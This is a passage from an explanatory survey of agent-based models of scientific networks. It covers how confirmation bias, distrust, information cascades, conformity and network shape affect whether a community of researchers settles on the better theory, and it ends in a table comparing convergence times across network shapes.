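Agents with firmer opinions reject more reports. Suppose two agents both expect a theory to succeed half the time, but one holds this opinion weakly (α = β = 2) and the other firmly (α = β = 50). If a colleague reports 650 successes in 1,000 tries, then at *t* = 0.25 the first agent accepts the report about 19% of the time and the second about 10%.

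In each kind of network that Gabriel and O'Connor tried, the more biased the agents were, the more often the group agreed on the better theory. With *t* = 0.25 and a 50% chance of a link between any two agents, groups of four reached the correct consensus 76% of the time, groups of six 88%, and groups of 25 more than 99%. When agents could also reject their own results, the first two figures rose to 82% and 91%. Bias could do little to improve the results of large groups, which nearly always succeeded anyway.

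Calling this level of bias moderate is a little misleading. λ is the probability an agent assigns to the exact number of successes reported, and with 1,000 tries every exact number is improbable. An agent who considers all success rates equally likely gives each possible report a probability of about 0.001, so at *t* = 0.25 she rejects 82% of her colleagues' reports. Even an agent who is certain that the rate is 0.5 rejects a report of exactly 500 successes 60% of the time. Much of the benefit could therefore come from agents accepting fewer reports of every kind, which would make this bias another way of thinning out the network.

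A second version of the model partly addresses this objection. When deciding whether to accept a report, an agent considers only which theory the results favour and how probable she thinks it is that this theory is better. An undecided agent puts that probability at about one half, so at *t* = 0.25 she accepts about 84% of reports. More bias still led to better outcomes, so the benefit evidently doesn't depend on agents discarding most of the evidence, though they still discard some.

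Bias slowed agreement, sometimes dramatically. Gabriel and O'Connor ran each simulation until the group reached a stable state, so their results do not reflect the delay. They say many groups would have looked polarized if the simulations had stopped at a fixed time. Bias also harms individual agents, because someone who ignores free and relevant evidence can expect to make worse choices in the meantime, even if her group is more likely to find the better theory in the end.

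In the first version of Gabriel and O'Connor's model, agents sometimes ignored unwelcome results, but every report had some chance of being accepted, and given enough time this was enough for the group to agree. They also tried a rule under which agents discard every report they consider less probable than some threshold. Groups could then split permanently, because agents who had come to think badly of the better theory found evidence for it too improbable and always discarded it. The stricter the threshold, the less often groups agreed, whether rightly or wrongly. A little of this bias sometimes helped slightly, but at high levels fewer agents held true beliefs on average.

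### Distrusting some colleagues

Agents can also discount a report because of who sent it. Jingyi Wu modeled a community in which a dominant group ignores or undervalues the evidence of a marginalized group, while the marginalized group listens to everyone. As Wu and O'Connor describe the result, the marginalized researchers reach true beliefs more often than they would if everyone listened to everyone. The dominant group has less evidence, so its members spend longer testing theories that look unpromising. The marginalized researchers learn from those tests and from their own.

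The four agents from the previous section show how this can happen. They had credences of 0.45, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.65 in theory B, and the last three got 3, 5 and 6 successes in ten tests. When everyone saw all the results, all four dropped B. Now suppose agents 3 and 4 ignore agents 1 and 2. Without agent 2's three successes in ten, their credences rise to 0.77 and 0.81, and they keep testing B. Agents 1 and 2 see all the results and fall to 0.27 and 0.35. If agents 3 and 4 then get six successes each, which is average if B is better, agents 1 and 2 rise to 0.65 and 0.73 and start testing B again.

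The outcome would have been bad if agents 1 and 2 had instead ignored agents 3 and 4. Agents 1 and 2 would have seen only the worst results and dropped B, and agents 3 and 4, who would have seen all the results, would have dropped it too. The advantage Wu found is an average over many runs, and it goes to the people who listen. The dominant group can settle on the worse theory even when the people it ignores have found the better one.

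A company that reads the scientific literature but publishes nothing is in the same position as the marginalized group, because it sees everyone's evidence and no one else sees its own. Wu modelled this case separately and found that a small group reached true beliefs more often when it withheld its results than when it shared them. Everyone else had less evidence and so explored longer, and the group could benefit from that exploration.

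Sina Fazelpour and Daniel Steel studied distrust between two subgroups that each discount the other's results. According to Wu and O'Connor, moderate distrust improved the whole community's learning because different practices survived for longer. Very high distrust harmed it because so little information passed between the subgroups that they were less likely to agree before the simulation ended. Something similar happened to Zollman's stubborn agents in sparse networks.

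Distrust does more harm when it depends on differences in belief. In a model by Cailin O’Connor and James Weatherall, agents give less weight to evidence from people whose beliefs are further from their own. An agent who favours the better theory tests it, gets good results and grows more confident. This moves her further from the sceptics, who therefore give her next results even less weight. If distrust grows steeply enough with distance, the sceptics eventually ignore her, and the community stays divided even though some members have plenty of evidence for the better theory.

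In Fazelpour and Steel's model, agents do not trust a colleague less just because she believes something different. A sceptic can still learn from believers in her own subgroup, and evidence continues to cross between subgroups as long as they give each other some weight. Gabriel and O'Connor compare several of these models and observe that lasting polarization appears only when agents begin to ignore some of their peers' data entirely. This may be too reassuring for a real community, because evidence that is given very little weight could take longer to change minds than the researchers' careers last.

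Some people will never change their minds. Zollman's stubborn agents eventually do, given enough evidence, because their starting parameters are large but finite. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner instead considered permanently biased agents, one of whom may prevent the group from ever agreeing. Such agents have real counterparts, because some people have a financial interest in the answer. Holman and Bruner later pointed out that when scientists use a variety of methods, a company doesn't need to corrupt anyone, because it can fund the scientists whose methods tend to give the results it likes.

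This gives industry a reason to want more diversity than science needs. Wu and O'Connor cite the tobacco companies that funded research on asbestos to cast doubt on smoking as a main cause of lung disease. The research widened the range of hypotheses under study and helped delay action on a question that already had a good answer.

### What a community could adopt

The bandit models alone are not much help in choosing a policy, because so many different factors produce the same benefit. Wu and O'Connor therefore ask which of these factors a community could create on purpose, and what other effects that would have.

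They reject the most obvious lesson of Zollman's work, that scientists should communicate less. Slowing journal publication or ending funding for conferences would delay progress on easy problems, where diversity brings little benefit, and nobody can be sure in advance which problems are easy. On hard problems, it would deprive researchers of data when data are difficult to get. It would also weaken the norm that academic scientists share their findings, which is useful for many reasons unrelated to theory choice.

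They make an exception for work that is kept separate for a limited time and then compared. Their example is the Event Horizon Telescope, the collaboration behind the first image of a black hole. Four teams working in isolation developed their own methods for turning the telescope data into an image, tested them on test data, and made their images from the real data before meeting to compare them. Because the images were similar, the collaboration could be more confident that they showed something real.

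Working apart made it less likely that all four teams would make the same mistake. Suppose each team had a 10% chance of producing some feature that wasn't there, and their mistakes were independent. All four would then make the same mistake at most once in 10,000 times. If they had talked throughout, one team's plausible error could have spread to the rest. Working apart did not protect against faults in the data, which all the teams shared.

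The teams, however, were all trying to answer the same question in different ways, so they were not keeping rival theories alive. Wu and O'Connor make the same point about "many labs" projects in psychology, in which several groups test one hypothesis independently before they pool their results. The benefits are related to those in the bandit models, but not the same. Even so, the practice avoids one of the main objections to limiting communication, because everyone knows when the limits will end and nothing stays hidden permanently.

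The models of bias and injustice describe conditions that already exist, and Wu and O'Connor don't recommend encouraging those conditions. Few scientists would knowingly reason badly for the good of the group. Stubborn dissent can also damage public trust in science, they note, citing Carlos Santana. It is less clear whether anyone should try to reduce confirmation bias, since mild bias may do some good. Gabriel and O'Connor add that in groups outside science, where nobody can coordinate exploration, confirmation bias may provide benefits that more efficient methods can't.

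Wu and O'Connor object more firmly to ignoring marginalized researchers, because it wrongs them, denies them credit and can polarize the field. They recommend promoting these researchers' work so that the whole community learns what they have found. They also support Fazelpour and Steel's case for greater demographic diversity, which rests partly on diversity reducing conformity within groups, but they warn that this case doesn't justify preserving distrust. For similar reasons, they think industry should have to share its results, perhaps after a set period or with patent protection.

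These recommendations fit the models only if the sharing comes late enough. The people who were ignored, or who kept their results secret, did well because everyone else explored for longer. If everyone had shared everything from the beginning, the community would have been a complete network, with the usual risk of abandoning the better theory. A delay before companies must publish could preserve some of the benefit and would leave them a reason to pay for the research. Deliberately waiting to listen to marginalized researchers would be unjust, so the case for listening to them has to rest on fairness and on what they already know. Any exploration lost by listening to them sooner would have to come from somewhere else.

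Wu and O'Connor prefer to keep rival theories alive through funding. An agency can give most of its money to the theories that look best and reserve a smaller amount for the others. If it paid one of the ten researchers whose credence had dropped to 0.4 to work on theory B, that researcher would produce one experiment per round, as much as if all ten explored 10% of the time. Nobody has to be biased or badly informed, and everyone can see all the results. The funder pays for exploration that no individual wanted to take on. It can also spend more on unpopular theories where accuracy matters most and less where a field needs a decent answer quickly. It can cut funding for fringe work on questions as settled as whether humans are warming the climate.

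A grant like this usually has to be long-term. A researcher who works with simulations can change topics easily, but a laboratory with specialised equipment can't switch to the less popular theory for one round in ten. It makes more sense to keep a few laboratories on that theory permanently, with grants that continue even when their results look unpromising. Their members run a greater risk of never discovering anything, and Wu and O’Connor think fairness may require compensating them.

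Funders have less control over research than this suggests. Academic scientists choose their own topics, and many fields have several funders who would have to coordinate. In the United States, businesses carry out 75% of research and development and pay for 72% of it, and their priorities may differ from those of a public agency. A funder also needs to know who is working on what, and which theories are promising. In the bandit model this is easy, because every result is a success or a failure that anyone can count, but real experts disagree about what a result means and whether two results are comparable.

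Wu and O'Connor suggest that funding agencies use lotteries. An agency would reject the clearly inadequate proposals, perhaps accept a few outstanding ones, and choose at random among the rest. Reviewers tend to prefer safe and familiar projects, and a lottery gives other projects a chance without anyone having to decide which unpopular idea deserves support. The agency could also weight the draw towards the approaches it prefers, which is close to the statisticians' rule of mostly using the best option and occasionally trying another.

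In medicine, ethics limits the use of these methods. Under the principle of equipoise, doctors may enrol patients in a trial only if they are uncertain which treatment is better. While the profession is divided, a funder can support doctors on both sides, each testing the treatment they prefer. As more doctors come to favour one treatment, fewer can ethically test the other. According to the model, another test would be most valuable when a premature consensus is nearly complete, but by then there may be hardly anyone left who is allowed to run it.

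## What changes when researchers share opinions or arguments instead of data

The agents in the bandit models share only their test results. Real researchers also share their conclusions, adopt parts of each other's theories, and argue. In a field where experiments are rare or expensive, they may have little else to share. A colleague's conclusion is quicker to take in than her data, but it doesn't show how strong her evidence was or how much of it came from other people.

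### A cascade with marbles

A large bag of marbles is equally likely to be 60% red and 40% blue or 40% red and 60% blue. People take turns drawing three marbles, putting them back, and announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. Everyone hears the announcements but sees only their own marbles. They all reason correctly and say what they believe.

Suppose the first person draws mostly red and the next three draw mostly blue:

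| Person | Marbles drawn | Her probability that the bag is mostly red | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 red, 1 blue | 0.60 | Red |
| 2 | 1 red, 2 blue | 0.55 | Red |
| 3 | 1 red, 2 blue | 0.59 | Red |
| 4 | 1 red, 2 blue | 0.64 | Red |

Each red marble multiplies the odds of a mostly red bag by 1.5, and each blue one divides them by 1.5. The first announcement shows that person 1 drew at least two reds, which is 1.84 times as likely if the bag is mostly red. Person 2 therefore starts from odds of 1.84. Her two blues and one red reduce them to 1.23, so she announces red. Person 3 can work out that only three blues would have made her announce blue, so he learns only that she did not draw three blues, which multiplies the odds by just 1.19. By person 4's turn, the announcements alone have raised the odds to 2.62. Her two blues and one red reduce them to 1.75, so she rationally announces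 red.

Together, the four have drawn seven blue marbles and five red. Anyone who saw all twelve would put the probability that the bag is mostly blue at 0.69.

If person 5 also announces red, the odds reach 3.74. Drawing three blue marbles would divide the odds by only 3.375, so person 6 will announce red whatever she draws, and so will everyone after her. These announcements carry no information, so the odds stay at 3.74 however many people speak. If the bag is mostly blue, the first five people will all announce red about 13% of the time.

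Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee first pointed out in 1992 that people who make rational choices by watching others can herd towards a bad option. Evidence keeps arriving here because people keep drawing marbles, whereas in the bandit model it stops. If a hundred people showed what they had drawn, they would almost certainly get the right answer.

The cascade lasts because no draw can outweigh odds above 3.375. If private evidence could be arbitrarily strong, the cascade would eventually break, because somebody would get evidence strong enough to contradict everyone before her. Mohseni and Williams (2019) call such evidence unbounded in *Truth and Conformity on Networks*, and rely on a theorem by Smith and Sørensen that people with unbounded evidence almost surely come to believe the truth in the long run.

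A community can take a very long time to correct a wrong consensus. In Mohseni and Williams's simulations, a piece of private evidence is a number σ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by σ/(1 − σ). If the public evidence makes the wrong answer 99% likely, a person needs a σ above 0.99 to overturn it, and she has about a 2% chance of getting one. If it makes the wrong answer 99.9% likely, her chance is about 0.2%. A field that can run only small or ambiguous studies may be closer to the marble example, where no single person's evidence is strong enough to overturn the public evidence.

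### Repeating an opinion

Each person in the marble example speaks once, but researchers repeat themselves. Suppose a colleague endorses a hypothesis because of one result from a test that is right 60% of the time. This should raise an undecided listener's credence to 0.6. If she hears the endorsement five times and counts each as new evidence, her credence rises to 0.88.

Angere and Olsson (2017), in *Publish Late, Publish Rarely!*, simulated groups of 25 agents who could tell each other only that a proposition was true or that it was false. The agents also investigated the proposition, and on average their results were right more often than wrong. They treated their sources as independent and trusted a source less when it reported something they found implausible. The average credence in the truth rose about five times as much when no one communicated as when everyone could talk to everyone.

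Changes in trust help explain this. An agent who keeps hearing the wrong answer may start to doubt her own results, even if they are right. She can come to distrust her own research so much that she takes each result as evidence for the opposite conclusion.

Requiring agents to be more certain before they spoke made no difference on its own, but letting them repeat an opinion only after getting a new supporting result of their own did help. Under this rule, adding links never reduced the average credence in the truth. A looser rule, which also let agents repeat themselves after hearing new support from somebody else, helped somewhat less. Angere and Olsson admit that under the looser rule, three agents in a ring could still talk one another into greater confidence.

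Neither rule made majority opinion much more reliable, and it was still most reliable when agents communicated rarely or not at all. A majority of independent people can be more reliable than any one of them, but talking makes them less independent.

Angere and Olsson conclude that scientists should publish late and rarely. This is a stronger conclusion than their simulations support, because much of the harm came from repetition, and a researcher with new results every month could publish monthly without repeating herself. Real researchers can also report weak evidence as weak, which the simulated agents cannot do.

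### The wish to agree

So far, everyone has said what she believes. Weatherall and O'Connor, in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, add conformity, a preference for acting as one's neighbours do, to a bandit model in which agents still share all their results. The value an agent puts on using theory A is

*k*(*a* − *b*) + her estimate of A's success rate,

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of her neighbours who used A and B in the last round, and *k* is the strength of her wish to conform. She values B in the same way, with *a* and *b* reversed. She therefore uses B only if she thinks its success rate is higher than A's by more than 2*k*(*a* − *b*).

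Suppose theory A succeeds 50% of the time and theory B 55%, and ten agents form a complete network. If the other nine use A, an agent will use B only if she thinks it is better by more than 18*k*. Even if she knows the true success rates, she will stay with A whenever *k* is above about 0.003. In a cycle, an agent with one neighbour using A and one using B feels no net pressure and can follow the evidence, so B can spread from neighbour to neighbour.

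Weatherall and O'Connor simulated ten agents with these success rates, each running five tests per round. In randomly generated networks without conformity, all the agents ended up using the better theory in 96% of runs. When *k* was 0.1, the figure fell to 55%, barely better than chance. In the paper's 2023 corrected version, the figure at this level of conformity was 87% for the cycle but only 57% for the wheel. The agent at the hub of the wheel has the most influence and is also under the most pressure to conform.

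Strong conformity lowered accuracy even more when agents had more options. Agents choosing among five theories found the best one more than 88% of the time without conformity, but only 19% of the time when *k* was 0.5, which is about as often as they would have by choosing at random.

Conformity can also make a community look more united than it is. In the random networks with *k* at 0.1, all the agents used the same theory in 99% of runs, but they all believed it was the better one in only about 16%. Weatherall and O'Connor compare this with the case of Charles Maitland, an eighteenth-century physician who had seen variolation, an early form of smallpox inoculation, work in Turkey. He was still reluctant to perform it in front of his English colleagues.

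In some networks, conformity divides people permanently. Weatherall and O'Connor modeled two tightly connected groups joined by a single link. When conformity was strong enough, the groups settled on different theories in 25% to 50% of runs. The agent who can see the other group's results may learn that the other group's theory is better, but she keeps doing what her own group does, so she never produces the results that might persuade them. This lasting split does not occur in the cycle, the wheel or the complete network.

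Conformity has some advantages. In the cycle, it could cut the time it took everyone to adopt the better theory by 25% or more, with little loss of reliability. In the complete network, conformity sometimes improved agents' choices if they occasionally ignored the pressure and tried the theory they believed in, because minority opinions then survived longer. Zollman had earlier described another case, in which agents get private information only at the start. Following the majority is then a way to pool what they know. If nine people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, their majority is right 73% of the time. As Weatherall and O'Connor point out, this benefit mostly disappears if people can share their evidence directly. Buechel, Hellmann and Klößner (2014), in *Opinion Dynamics and Wisdom under Conformity*, modelled people who average the opinions they hear, and found that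 misstating opinions to fit in need not make the group less accurate.

### Allowing for other people's conformity

People who know that their colleagues want to fit in can discount what those colleagues say. In Mohseni and Williams's model, an agent decides what to say by weighing both the probability that a statement is true and the share of her neighbours who are making it. If she gives truth a weight of 0.6 and all her neighbours disagree with her, she will contradict them only if she is more than 83% sure she is right. The others don't know exactly how much she cares about truth, but they can infer that someone who contradicts all her neighbours probably cares a lot and has good evidence. They learn much less when she agrees with all of her neighbours.

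Everyone in this model hears every statement, whatever the network's structure. The links determine only whose approval each agent wants, so a denser network does not spread more information. On average, agents' statements are most informative when their neighbours are evenly divided, because the pressures to please each side cancel out and the agents say what they think.

In simulations of up to 20 agents, the cycle did best. When a cycle is near consensus, each neighbour of a lone dissenter has one neighbour on each side of the question, so both can speak freely. The star did worst, because everyone outside the centre is linked only to the central agent and is always under full pressure to agree with her. The complete network was the most informative when the community was evenly split, but premature consensus is not the danger then.

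These results also favour sparse networks, but because having fewer links protects people from social pressure. In Zollman's model, it protects them from one another's chance misleading results.

The two models of conformity have different long-run outcomes. Mohseni and Williams prove that their agents eventually all believe and state the truth, provided that evidence is unbounded and some agents care enough about being right. Weatherall and O'Connor's agents can stay wrong indefinitely. One important difference is that Mohseni and Williams's agents keep getting evidence about the question whatever they say, while Weatherall and O'Connor's agents get evidence only about theories that they or their neighbours use.

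### Copying what seems to work

Copying a successful theory looks safer than following an opinion, because the theory has a record of success. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, tested this in 2,301 simulations of 20 to 200 scientists studying a world with some regular patterns surrounded by random noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from data. The scientists exchange data, and those whose theories fit the data poorly tend to copy parts of theories that seem to fit better. They can judge a theory only by the data they have collected, but Louis and Dubova can also check it against the rest of the simulated world.

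The scientists overestimated their theories even when nobody copied anyone, and a strong preference for apparently successful theories increased the overestimation. This preference hardly changed the average true quality of the theories (the correlation was −0.05), but it improved the worst quarter (0.36) and made the best quarter considerably worse (−0.57). It also made the predictions of scientists studying the same part of the world much more similar. Copying apparently successful theories could therefore help a field that mainly needs to avoid bad theories, but hurt a field that depends on finding an exceptionally good theory.

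Louis and Dubova also searched for the settings that made theories look as successful as possible. Compared with random settings, these ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success and the 32nd for actual success. The settings they found combined complex theories with a strong tendency to copy success. A complex theory can fit the noise in its own data, so it can look excellent there and do worse when tested on other data.

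Copying a colleague's theory can still pass on useful information, since part of the theory may capture a pattern in data that the copier has never seen. The danger comes from judging the theory by the same data that shaped it. In each of Louis and Dubova's simulations, all the scientists copy to the same degree, so the results don't show how a community would do if only some of its members copied.

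### Exchanging arguments

A listener can check an argument but not a bare opinion. In *Examining network effects in an argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*, Borg, Frey and colleagues simulate scientists who explore rival theories made up of arguments. Their model uses abstract argumentation, a formal method that records which arguments attack which, but not their content. A theory can defend an argument if it contains a reply to every attack on that argument. The scientists gradually discover arguments and attacks, tell their contacts about some of them, and move towards the theory they can defend best.

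Suppose someone objects to a claim of a theory, and there is a good reply. A scientist who has heard only the claim and the objection may abandon the theory. If a colleague tells her the reply, she has a reason to return to the theory.

Borg and colleagues found that more connected scientists tended to be more efficient, as long as communication didn't take too much time away from research. The best theory in the model has a reply to every objection, so a scientist who gives up on it usually hasn't heard one of the replies. The example suggests that more contacts help by giving her a better chance of hearing it. An objection stops being a problem once people know the reply, unlike an unlucky experiment in the bandit model. Borg and colleagues also point out that Zollman's simulations concern a fringe case, in which the theories are almost equally good.

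Stubbornness was less useful here than in Zollman's complete network. Scientists seemed to do worse overall when they stayed with an argument under attack while looking for a defence. Borg and colleagues suggest that this persistence protected the inferior theories as well as the best one.

The model assumes that everyone can recognise a successful reply. But experts often disagree about whether someone has answered an objection, and a scientist who can't judge for herself may have to ask her colleagues what they think, which means relying on opinions again.

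### Different kinds of sharing on the same problem

These models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell how much depends on what people share. *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*, Assaad's paper for the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference, compares several kinds of communication under identical conditions. Ten agents investigate one hypothesis for 100 rounds. Each agent gets one new result per round, with a 51% to 90% chance of being right, depending on the simulation. In parallel versions of each run, the agents either share their results, average their credences with their neighbours', state only whether they believe the hypothesis, or don't communicate.

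When the agents interpreted the evidence correctly, sharing results worked best and averaging came second. Yes-or-no statements were generally worse than no communication, and they were the only kind of communication that led whole groups to agree on the wrong answer. Agents treat each statement as if it were a new result. An agent with eight neighbours hears eight statements for every result of her own. If all eight say no, one favourable result does little to change her belief.

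The ranking changed when Assaad gave the agents biases in how they read evidence. If the evidence was weak, sharing results could be worse than sharing nothing, while averaging did best because the agents' errors partly cancelled out. For example, if results are right 51% of the time, a favourable one should multiply the odds that the hypothesis is true by 1.04. An agent with the strongest negative bias multiplies them by 0.94 instead, so each favourable result makes her more confident that the hypothesis is false.

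Assaad's results do not contradict Zollman's. Assaad's agents get a new result every round whatever they believe, so evidence keeps arriving even if they give up on the hypothesis. He also averaged his results over networks of different densities, so they don't show whether sparse networks did better.

Repeated opinions and pressure to conform can speed up agreement without adding evidence. The first opinion adds some evidence, but opinions that follow other people's add less. In the marble example, the first announcement of red multiplies the odds by 1.84, the next four multiply them by 1.19 each, and later ones leave them unchanged. A hundred people who agree may therefore provide no more evidence than the first five. When people average their opinions, they learn how confident others are but not why, so a study that two colleagues have both read can be counted twice. Copying a theory may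 spread a real discovery, but the number of people who have copied it is not further evidence that it is true, whereas new results and new arguments are.

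## How far the result depends on the model's settings

The modeller's choice of settings affects how often a dense network abandons the better theory. Zollman's first simulations used groups of at most ten agents and theories whose success rates differed by 0.001. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the simulations over a much wider range of settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* reports that sparse networks had a notable advantage in only a small part of that range.

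They varied the gap between the two theories' success rates from 0.001 to 0.2, the number of tests each agent runs per round from one to several thousand, and group size from four to 100. For each combination, they simulated at least 10,000 groups and measured the share that reached the better theory in a cycle and in a complete network. They call the difference between these two shares the Zollman effect.

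### The gap between the theories

With ten agents, 1,000 tests per round and a gap of 0.001, the cycle's lead over the complete network was about eight percentage points. When Rosenstock and her colleagues widened the gap to 0.01, the lead fell below two points. At gaps of 0.025 or more, the lead disappeared.

The reason is how much luck affects a round of tests. If a theory succeeds about half the time, the success rate an agent observes in *n* tests has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√*n*. For 1,000 tests this is 0.016, which is sixteen times a gap of 0.001 between the two theories' success rates but a sixth of a gap of 0.1. The table shows the effect on one agent who runs 1,000 tests of theory B when B is better.

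| Gap | Standard deviation divided by gap | Chance of more failures than successes | Effect of an average round on the odds that B is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16 | 46% | multiplies them by 1.008 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 25% | multiplies them by 2.2 |
| 0.025 | 0.6 | 5% | multiplies them by 150 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | less than one in ten billion | multiplies them by about 10³⁵ |

At the smallest gap, an average round hardly changes anyone's mind. Credences drift up and down for many rounds, so the group has many opportunities to give up on B. At a gap of 0.025, an agent who starts out barely favouring B is about 99% confident in it after one average round. At 0.1, only groups in which all ten agents start below 0.5 are still at risk, because nobody in them ever tests B. The chance of this is 1 in 1,024 on any network.

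Zollman reported that the cycle did better than the complete network whatever the size of the gap. He may be right, since Rosenstock and her colleagues never saw the complete network do better in their version of his simulations. But over much of the range, any advantage the cycle had was too small for them to detect.

### The number of tests per round

The problem also becomes harder when people do less testing before they reconsider. Rosenstock and her colleagues fixed the gap at 0.01, kept ten agents, and varied the number of tests per round from ten to 10,000. The cycle's advantage grew as the number of tests fell. With ten tests, the standard deviation is 0.16, again sixteen times the gap, so by this measure the problem is as hard as Zollman's, which had a gap of 0.001 and 1,000 tests per round.

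Agents need about the same total amount of data to make up their minds however they divide it into rounds, but larger rounds give them fewer occasions to drop B because of a short run of bad luck. Suppose an agent in a cycle needs 1,200 results, and she and both her neighbours are testing B. She gets those results in 20 rounds if each of them runs 20 tests per round, and in four rounds if each runs 100. Since she can reconsider only at the end of a round, the larger rounds cut her occasions to drop B from 20 to four.

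### The number of researchers

Larger groups are less likely to settle prematurely on the worse theory because they probably include someone who starts out very confident in the better one.

Take an agent with credence *c* in B, whose odds against B are (1 − *c*)/*c*. If B is better and its success rate is 0.5 + *e*, each success multiplies those odds by (0.5 − *e*)/(0.5 + *e*), and each failure multiplies them by the inverse. Weighting each factor by its probability gives an average of

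(0.5 − *e*) + (0.5 + *e*) = 1.

The odds against B therefore behave like a gambler's money in a fair game, with no tendency to rise or fall on average. The game ends when they reach 1 and the agent gives up, or when they get so close to 0 that she is practically certain B is better. For the average to stay where it started, the chance of ending at 1 must equal the starting odds. An agent who starts above 0.5 thus gives up on the better theory with a probability of about

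(1 − *c*)/*c*.

The estimated probability is 67% for a starting credence of 0.6 and 11% for 0.9. These figures are too high if each round contains a lot of evidence, because the odds can then jump well past 1 instead of just reaching it.

In a complete network, all agents see the same results, so their odds change by the same factor and the group abandons B only when its most optimistic member does. If *N* agents have random starting credences, the chance that the group abandons B averages about 1/(*N* − 1). For ten agents that is 11%, which matches the 89% success rate in the simulations. For 100 agents it is 1%, and Rosenstock and colleagues found that complete networks of 100 succeeded 99.12% of the time.

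The gap doesn't appear in this formula. When evidence comes in small enough pieces, a wider gap lets the group finish sooner but doesn't make it much less likely to be wrong. A wide gap protects the group from error only when each round brings enough evidence to settle the question almost at once.

In a cycle of 100 agents, every simulated group found the better theory, but agreement took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 in the complete network. Choosing the cycle would keep about one group in 114 from settling on the wrong theory, but agreement would take about a hundred times as long. As groups get larger, the extra time keeps growing and the benefit shrinks.

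The smallest groups may not benefit much either. In a 2016 draft of the paper, Rosenstock and her colleagues note that under some settings the cycle's advantage grew as groups went from four agents to about ten, then declined. An agent in a group of four has two neighbours in the cycle and three in the complete network, so the two networks are similar.

### Agents who explore

The agents in these simulations never test a theory they think is worse. Rosenstock and her colleagues also reanalysed Kummerfeld and Zollman's model, in which agents sometimes do. Eight agents choose between an option that always has a payoff of 0 and a risky one whose payoffs have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9. In each round an agent uses the option with the better record fifty times, except that with probability ε she tries the other one instead.

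Payoffs vary so much that the average of fifty tries has a standard deviation of about 1.3, so an agent's first fifty tries of the better option will average less than zero about 22% of the time. The cycle did better than the complete network at ε = 0.05, but worse at ε = 0.35. At the higher exploration rate, at least one of the eight agents tests the neglected option in about 97% of rounds, and in a complete network everyone sees the result immediately.

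Rosenstock and her colleagues then raised the mean payoff in steps from 1 to 4 and lowered the standard deviation from 9 to 3. Both changes shrank the cycle's advantage at low exploration and the complete network's advantage at high exploration. With a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3, the average of fifty tries is almost never below zero, so the connections between agents matter little. The researchers ran only 100 simulations per setting here, so these results are less precise than the others. Success in this model is the average payoff over all rounds, which penalises slow agreement, so the cycle's lead at low exploration is more impressive than a lead in final accuracy alone.

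### Does a near-tie matter?

If the danger is greatest when the theories are almost equally good, a community may lose little by choosing the wrong one. In the ten-agent case, the complete network's eight extra failures per hundred groups reduce successes by an average of only eight per 100,000 attempts.

In the groups of 100, the cycle needed 1,957 more rounds than the complete network. If half of the agents used the worse theory during those extra rounds, the cycle would make up the resulting loss only after about 110,000 rounds, and few scientific questions stay open or interesting for that long.

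But a small difference per attempt can be large in total. If doctors give a treatment to ten million people, one extra success per thousand is 10,000 people. The gap also doesn't have to be tiny when data are scarce. With one test per round, the standard deviation is 0.5, which is sixteen times a gap of about 0.03. Doctors treating a rare disease might be in this position, and three more cures per hundred patients would be well worth having. However, the 2016 draft reports that the effect disappears when the gap is large enough, even if agents run few tests.

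The best reply is that two theories can have similar records now and very different ones later. Frey and Šešelja give an example from medicine in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. In the first half of the twentieth century, bacteria and excess stomach acid seemed equally promising as explanations of peptic ulcers. Today antibiotics succeed in about 90% of cases and antacids in less than 30%. Someone choosing between the hypotheses in 1940 had about equally strong evidence for each, even though one would lead to a much more effective treatment.

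### Theories that improve and researchers who hesitate

In *Robustness and Idealizations in Agent-Based Models of Scientific Interaction*, Frey and Šešelja (2018) let success rates change over time and altered several of Zollman's other assumptions. Their two theories start with Zollman's success rates of 0.5 and 0.499. Every 100 rounds, the better theory's rate moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 1, and the worse theory's rate moves a thousandth of the remaining distance towards 0. After ten steps the rates are 0.505 and 0.494, and after a hundred they are about 0.55 and 0.45.

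A group that settles on the worse theory will therefore see its results get worse and will eventually go back to the better one. Since every group eventually settles on the better theory, Frey and Šešelja measured how long this took. They simulated groups of 4 to 11 scientists for up to 100,000 rounds, with 10,000 runs of each scenario.

Some scenarios include criticism. When a scientist hears that the rival theory is doing better than she expected, the success rate of her own theory takes an extra step in the direction it was already moving. The idea is that criticism exposes errors, which helps scientists working on a good theory and makes the faults of a bad one more obvious.

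They also gave scientists two kinds of caution. With inertia, a scientist switches only after the rival theory has looked better for ten rounds. With a margin, she counts the rival as better only if she thinks its success rate is at least 0.1 higher. The cycle was faster than the complete network only when the scientists had neither kind of caution. With either one, it had no advantage and was sometimes slower.

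Inertia and margins have much the same effect as the stubborn starting beliefs in Zollman's simulations. Frey and Šešelja report that if those simulations run far enough past his cutoff, stubborn agents reach the better theory in every network.

Both kinds of caution seem realistic for laboratories, which can't easily change topics, and that is a strong reason not to apply the original result to them. The reason is weaker for researchers who can switch easily.

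The cycle did better on a different measure, the time a group spent agreeing on the worse theory. To make the model resemble the ulcer case, Frey and Šešelja kept only runs in which both theories had followers at the start. Groups in the cycle spent less time in this false consensus in every scenario they compared. They left out the scenario with a margin because its scientists never all agreed on the worse theory. Presumably, cautious scientists in a cycle still spend less time in a false consensus but lose the time they save while the right answer spreads. Even on this measure, making the scientists more cautious could help more than changing the network.

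### Larger groups and other shapes

A comparison of cycles with complete networks leaves out most of the networks a real community might have. *Ignorance in Social Networks* reports simulations of Zollman's first model with up to 64 agents and several other shapes. In one set, the gap was 0.001 and each agent ran 64 tests per round. Complete networks that found the better theory took 419 rounds on average. The other networks all had a density of about 0.03 and took far longer:

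| Network of 64 agents | Average rounds to agree on the better theory |
|---|---|
| Star (everyone linked only to a central agent) | 68,818 |
| Cycle | 109,127 |
| Preferential attachment (newcomers tend to link to well-connected agents) | 119,976 |
| Small world (a ring with some links moved at random) | 120,596 |

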